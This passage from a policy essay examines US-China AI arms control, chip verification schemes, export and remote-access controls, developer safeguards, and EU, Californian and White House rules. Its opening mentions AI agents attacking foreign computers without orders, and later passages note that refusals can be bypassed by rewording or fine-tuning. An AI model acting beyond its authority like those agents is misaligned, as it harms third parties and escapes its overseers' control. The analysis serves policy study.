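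The dialogue does not limit any weapon. Its most practical part is the incident channel. If an AI agent attacked foreign computers without orders, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face, the government responsible could explain what had happened and help stop the attack. But the victim would have to believe the explanation, and a government would also claim an accident after a deliberate attack. A channel also works only if both sides use it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

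The two governments could go further with rules about behaviour they can observe. The CNAS report suggests agreeing how autonomous ships should act near other vessels, whatever software they run. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 is a good precedent. In it, the American and Soviet navies promised to signal their intentions when close to each other and not to simulate attacks on each other's ships. An agreement on autonomous ships would meet most of Lamberth and Scharre's conditions. It would involve only two states, neither would have to give up a weapon it values, and each navy could check compliance with the radar and cameras it already carries.

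## Controls on chips, models and access

Governments cannot see from a distance what a rival's software can do, so those seeking to observe and limit AI have mostly focused on the chips that train and run large models.

### Why chips

Methods, know-how and data spread easily, but chips are physical objects that inspectors can count and sellers can refuse to supply. Few companies make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features.

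*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Such data centres may be hard to detect, and developers are getting better at spreading one training run across several sites.

Suppose a developer wants to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, using chips that each do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Each chip would do about 3.5 × 10²¹ operations in that time, so the developer would need about 29,000 chips. The chips and their cooling would draw roughly 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide from a government that monitors power lines and satellite images.

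If methods become three times as efficient in a year, the same result then takes a third of the operations and about 9,600 chips. After three years at that rate, it would take about 1,100 chips. A rule that covered only clusters of 20,000 chips or more would apply to the first run but to none of the later ones.

Better methods also help the owner of the original 29,000 chips, who can now do the equivalent of a run three times as large. Limits on chips are therefore better at keeping one country behind another than at keeping a particular capability out of everyone's reach. They are relevant mainly to the first premise of the argument, that a lead could bring dominance. They are also relevant to the third, that AI spreads, but they only delay the spread. They do nothing about programs that run on a home computer, such as the one that designed toxic molecules.

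Chips can also make a model more capable after it has been trained. Daley points out that a model can gain new abilities by doing more computation each time it answers, with no new training run for a monitor to notice.

### Checking how a rival uses its chips

Verification addresses the fourth premise, that rivals race because each fears what the other is doing. A government that could confirm its rival was holding back would have less reason to hurry.

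*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, divides verification into two parts. A state has to show that its declared work is what it claims to be, and that it is not doing undeclared work in known or hidden data centres. The paper considers only the use of thousands of chips for several months, which leaves out most universities and small firms. It describes six layers of evidence, each of which could in principle be enough to verify compliance.

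| Layer | How it would work | What exists |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip keeps a protected record of its work | Basic versions are common, but versions that both sides could trust are research |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted copy the data passing between chips, and software compares it with the declared work | Mostly research |
| Analogue sensors | Meters measure power use and similar signals, and trusted computers repeat samples of the declared work | Some existing sensors may be suitable, but the analysis is research |
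| Whistleblowers | Staff report breaches through a protected channel | States could start now |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | States could start now |
| National intelligence | Each state uses its own spies and electronic surveillance | States already do this |

Sensors and repeated samples would help account for how a data centre's chips are used. A data centre with 30,000 chips has 3 million chip-days available over 100 days. If its owner can prove that 2.7 million of them went on declared work, the other 300,000 are enough for about 10²⁵ operations. That rules out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations but not one of 10²⁵. As AI methods improve, a cheat could also do more with the unexplained chip-days.

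Inspectors could repeat samples of the work only in a data centre that both sides trusted with their secrets, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". They think another method, limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips, is relatively promising. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange corrections to its weights, whereas chips that answer questions only need to send out text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal connections and a very slow connection to the outside could still serve customers, but it could not join a large training run efficiently.

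This would create a visible difference between training a model and using one, which AI otherwise lacks. It would require physical access to the chips but only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to read any code. But it would not reveal whether the text was going to a hospital or an air force.

Inspectors could check where chips are with existing technology, by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras. Engineers have also proposed checking remotely, by timing how quickly a chip answers a message from a server. A signal in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip cannot be more than about 1,000 kilometres from the server. The chip would identify itself with a secret digital key, and the method would fail if anyone extracted the key.

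#### Hardware that both sides could trust

A more ambitious proposal, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts a second, secure processor next to each AI chip in a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm what the chip had done or stop it from breaking an agreed rule. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) considers how rival states could come to trust such a device. Each would suspect the other of building in a hidden weakness. People have long speculated, for example, that the US National Security Agency weakened two American encryption standards. One answer is to use two processors, one from each side, and lock the device if their outputs differ.

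Inspectors would also have to check that factories were building the devices correctly. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing one finished device in every thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, inspectors would have a 63 per cent chance of testing at least one. If the cheat slipped in the 29,000 needed for the training run above, inspectors would almost certainly test at least one. But stealing a trained model might require only one altered device, which would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being tested. The checks would therefore work much better against secret training than against theft.

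A device that can stop a chip from breaking rules can also block its legitimate uses. A state would be taking a large risk if its hospitals and power stations depended on chips that foreigners could switch off. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, but each party could then veto shutdowns aimed at its allies.

#### What states could use soon

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart judged that the vast majority of the verification methods they reviewed needed years of research. Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025 that, until researchers made substantial progress, a determined state could probably get round the hardware-based layers of verification. Verifying an agreement in the near future would therefore depend mainly on inspectors, spies and people willing to talk.

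If whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence each had a 40 per cent chance of exposing a secret project, and they failed independently, there would be a 78 per cent chance that at least one of them exposed it. But their failures could be linked. A government that staffed its project with a few very loyal people would weaken both whistleblowing and interviews, and would leave fewer people for foreign spies to recruit. Large projects would be harder to staff this way than small ones.

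Even perfect monitoring of chips would measure only how much computation went into a model, not what the model can do or how dangerous it is. Researchers are trying to work out from a model's weights how it reaches its answers, but Fujimoto and Benz do not think these methods yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

One side could instead test the other's model. Some Nvidia chips can already run programs in a sealed mode, which would let a foreign inspector test a model without copying its weights and keep the test questions hidden from the model's owner. Scher and Thiergart doubt that today's chips could resist a well-equipped government. They also think the tests are too immature to establish much of what the parties to a treaty would need to know.

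#### When better monitoring is better spying

Daley argues that progress in monitoring can make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year to check a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Americans asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so inspections would have helped, but they would also have created an opportunity for spying. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

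For AI, Daley imagines the United States and China agreeing to declare every training run above a certain size. Even bare reports that runs took place would, over time, show how often a laboratory experiments. A rival could combine these reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements to work out when the next model was due. It could also store the data and analyse it years later with better AI. A cautious government would therefore disclose less. Its rival would then be less sure of compliance and ask for more, and domestic opponents of the agreement could cite every conceivable way of cheating as proof that nobody could verify it.

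No agreement of this kind exists, so Daley's argument rests on the history of arms control and on plausible reasoning about how governments would respond. The danger also varies with the method. A chip's rough location reveals little that a satellite picture would not, while a full record of traffic between chips could expose a laboratory's most valuable secrets. Better instruments also sometimes let states ask for less access. American analysts, for example, stopped demanding inspections once they could recognise Soviet missiles from a distance. The risk Daley describes is serious for the most intrusive methods, which is a reason to begin with simple ones.

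He also recommends that scientists from both sides test methods together before their governments take fixed positions. Seismologists did this for nuclear testing, but it took them two decades. AI monitoring would have to be developed much faster. It would also have to detect violations quickly, because inspectors who discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished and copied the model are too late to prevent anything.

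Verification also offers little to a state that expects to win outright. Daley notes that a leader who believed a small lead would become lasting dominance would not want to warn its rival. Belief in the first premise can therefore prevent the agreements that would ease the fear behind the fourth.

### Export controls

A country can impose export controls without the consent of the country they target. The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not the company's newest. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing applications for such sales case by case instead of presuming they should be denied.

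Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions for selling H200 chips to China. A seller can ship to China and Macau no more than half the quantity it ships to American customers for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test the chips, Chinese buyers must have procedures for screening their own customers, and the US government collects a 25 per cent tariff when the chips pass through the United States. US rules still bar sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China.

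Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies asked to send 3.4 million chips to China and the department approved 879,000, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). Nearly a third were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as linked to the Chinese military. At the rate in the example above, 879,000 chips could do about 30 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once.

Most of the H200s approved for China seem not to have arrived. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says that about 600,000 were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large imports. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. With that many chips, a company would need about 290 days for the same run. In November Nvidia said it had stopped the shipments, without giving a reason.

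#### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could often rent one in another country. The US Commerce Department had advised that providing computing power was a service, not an export. That month, its Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), that departs from that advice. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had earlier urged Congress to give it the power to restrict remote access, apparently believing it did not already have it. The rule may therefore be open to challenge in court.

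The rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's estimate that the limit equals about 750 H200 chips.

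In 100 days, 750 such chips could do about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a fortieth of the 10²⁶ in the example run. The limit therefore allows ordinary business use but not the training of a leading model today. But if methods kept improving threefold a year, then after a little over three years a customer just under the limit could match the example run's result.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that bought chips for local customers needs permission before renting a large amount of computing power to a Chinese company. Exporters must keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers.

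The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts, because the government doesn't consider them a comparable threat. Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, because the chips might be diverted. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this requirement by reporting their shipments, so a Malaysian firm may have to wait for a licence that an American competitor in the same city doesn't need.

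Congress may soon tighten controls further. Eastland reported in early December, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, that congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills to the annual defence bill, though none had yet become law. Together, the bills cover AI chips, the equipment to make them, and the tracking of chips after export. Kasanmascheff (2026) explains in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that one of them, the AI OVERWATCH Act, as first introduced, would require the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then block a licence by passing a joint resolution, which the president could veto.

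The tracking bill, the Chip Security Act, would require a way of checking whether exported chips had been diverted. The industry's trade association called the idea "potentially infeasible". But *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, points out that the March version allowed "periodic" inspections as one way of complying. An owner who knows when inspectors are coming can prepare for them, so surprise visits would be much more useful.

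#### What the controls have achieved

The controls have made chips scarcer in China, but it is hard to say how much they have slowed Chinese AI. Singh (2026), in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that remote access could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026. A share that large suggests that Chinese companies could not get enough chips at home, though they may also rent abroad for other reasons. It also shows how much computing power the earlier rules left unrestricted.

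Singh also reports a social media post in which Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Blackwell chips. The claim needs confirmation. If it is right, the controls raised these companies' costs and made their supply less reliable, but did not keep them from using the best hardware.

Chinese models are about six months behind American ones by a rough measure, but this does not show how well the controls work, because nobody knows how large the gap would be without them. American companies also have more money to spend, and Chinese companies can narrow the gap by training their models on American models' answers.

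#### Whether the controls feed rivalry

Critics argue that the controls make the fourth premise come true. A Chinese official who sees the United States withholding chips may conclude that it wants to hold China down, and respond by treating AI as a contest for survival. After the November rule, China's commerce ministry promised "countermeasures" (The Vanguard USA, *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China*, 2026). Jensen Huang of Nvidia has argued that shutting American companies out of the market helps their Chinese competitors. He has an obvious commercial interest, but the argument doesn't depend on it, since Chinese companies that cannot buy from Nvidia can buy from someone else.

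Supporters of the controls can point out that when the United States relaxed them, Beijing restricted imports of the H200 anyway, because it wanted to depend less on American technology. China would probably seek its own chips under any American policy, and selling it H200s in the meantime would give it computing power without earning much goodwill. However, Beijing may have restricted imports because it had learned over the previous three years that the United States can withdraw an offer at any time, and events since then have reinforced that lesson.

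The controls also affect how a future AI agreement could be verified. Scher and Thiergart see them as helpful, because an agreement needs fewer members if only a few countries have large numbers of AI chips. But inspectors can follow chips from the factory only because so few factories make them. If the controls lead China to build a complete supply chain of its own, inspectors will have to watch two, one of them run by a government with little reason to let them in. To extend its lead, the United States may therefore be giving up some of its future ability to monitor AI.

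Baker and colleagues suggest that if a seller could verify how buyers use its chips, it could supply a Chinese hospital or shop and still refuse an army, so the United States would not need to restrict sales to a whole country. This would require hardware that researchers have yet to develop, and Chinese buyers would have to agree to let Americans monitor them.

### What developers can do

Controls on chips limit how much computing power people have. Developers can also limit what people do with a finished model. This addresses the second premise, that harmful and beneficial uses depend on the same capability.

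Many developers set capability thresholds, which are test results that oblige them to add safeguards. Ordinary users lose nothing while a model stays below the threshold. But the developer usually writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether the model has crossed it, and small differences in wording can matter a great deal. In June 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons.

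In refusal training, the developer gives the model many harmful requests, rewards answers that decline them, and adjusts the model's weights until it usually declines. Most large developers also add separate filters to screen requests and answers. Legitimate users keep full access to the model's other abilities, but the model sometimes refuses their requests by mistake, which affects toxicologists and security engineers most. Refusal training also doesn't remove harmful knowledge from the model, so a user who finds the right wording may still get it.

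A developer can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. This works best for a narrow subject that few people need, such as how to make a virus more infectious. However, vaccine researchers also lose that help, and the developer cannot restore it for approved users without training another version of the model. A determined user can also supply the missing documents with the question. Filtering is much less suitable for hacking, because a model learns to find flaws in software from the same code it learns programming from.

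#### Different versions for different users

Some developers now release one version of a model to the public and another to approved users. The public version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported in September 2026 that the company would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. Anthropic similarly offers its Claude Fable models to general customers and restricts its Claude Mythos models.

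Because the developer cannot separate harmful uses from legitimate ones, this approach sets access according to who the user is. The model can then give a full answer when a bank's security team asks it to find a way into a network, but refuse the same request from a stranger. The developer can also widen access once defenders have repaired their systems, or withdraw it from someone who misuses it.

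Like any check on users' credentials, restricted release mainly disadvantages people the developer does not know. It also gives a few American companies considerable power over who in the world can defend themselves well. Independent bodies could reduce this problem by vetting applicants against published criteria and hearing appeals, without opening the stronger version to everyone.

#### After the weights are public

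Most of these safeguards depend on the developer's control of its servers. Someone who downloads a model can run it without the filters, and further training on a modest number of examples can remove much of its tendency to refuse requests. A threshold still helps if the developer applies it before publishing the model, but not if someone discovers the danger afterwards. Restricted versions no longer prevent misuse if the unrestricted one leaks.

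Removing dangerous training data is a longer-lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse requests, because someone who downloads the model must supply the missing knowledge rather than just undo the refusal training. For a hard technical subject, this could take skill, data and computing power that many attackers lack but a government could supply.

Developers who rely on the other safeguards therefore have to protect their weights from theft. One method is to limit how much data can leave the data centre. If a model's weights fill 640 gigabytes and the limit is 10 gigabytes a day, a thief who secretly used the whole allowance would need more than two months to copy them. This works well for a model that produces text, but much less well for one that produces video.

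### Laws and pledges

Developers pay for all these safeguards themselves, so a competitor can save money by leaving them out. A law that binds every company in a market removes that advantage, and so addresses the commercial form of the race described in the fourth premise. It can also force a careless company to take precautions it would not otherwise take.

#### The European Union and California

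The European Union's AI Act has the widest reach. Since August 2025 it has required any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based, to document how it built the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, test models itself, order a developer to withdraw a model from the market, and impose fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

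A developer could reach 10²⁵ operations in 100 days with about 2,900 of the chips in the earlier example. As methods improve, models below that threshold will become more capable, so a fixed threshold would gradually miss more of the dangerous ones. The Commission can change the threshold and designate models below it, but it has to notice the danger first. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove copies people had already downloaded.

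The AI Act, the most demanding AI law in force, does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, because European governments wanted to keep control of their own defence. The exemption covers the uses that most worry campaigners against autonomous weapons, including targeting systems built for an army, whatever the risk to civilians. A general model that its developer also sells to the public remains subject to the Act's rules for such models.

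California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires less. Its main duties apply to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The fine for a breach can reach $1 million.

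That fine is small for a company with billions in revenue, and the law lets each developer decide what level of risk is acceptable. The law's protection for employees who report serious dangers may matter more. It resembles the whistleblower programmes that Baker and colleagues propose for treaties and needs no new technology. Kasanmascheff reports that members of Congress have drafted the FRONTIER Act, which would set a national minimum and generally let states keep laws that are at least as protective.

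#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it commits the companies to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

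The accord improves on a promise by a single company because five of the leading American developers and their main chip supplier accepted it on the same day, with the developers all taking on the same duties. An auditor might also find problems that a company had missed or preferred not to mention, but how much this helps depends on what the auditor may see and whether the public learns the results. Chinese developers did not sign, and the accord does not restrict what the Pentagon does with the companies' models. It also imposes no financial penalty on a company that cuts its safety tests to beat a rival, though the company would risk bad publicity and the president's displeasure.
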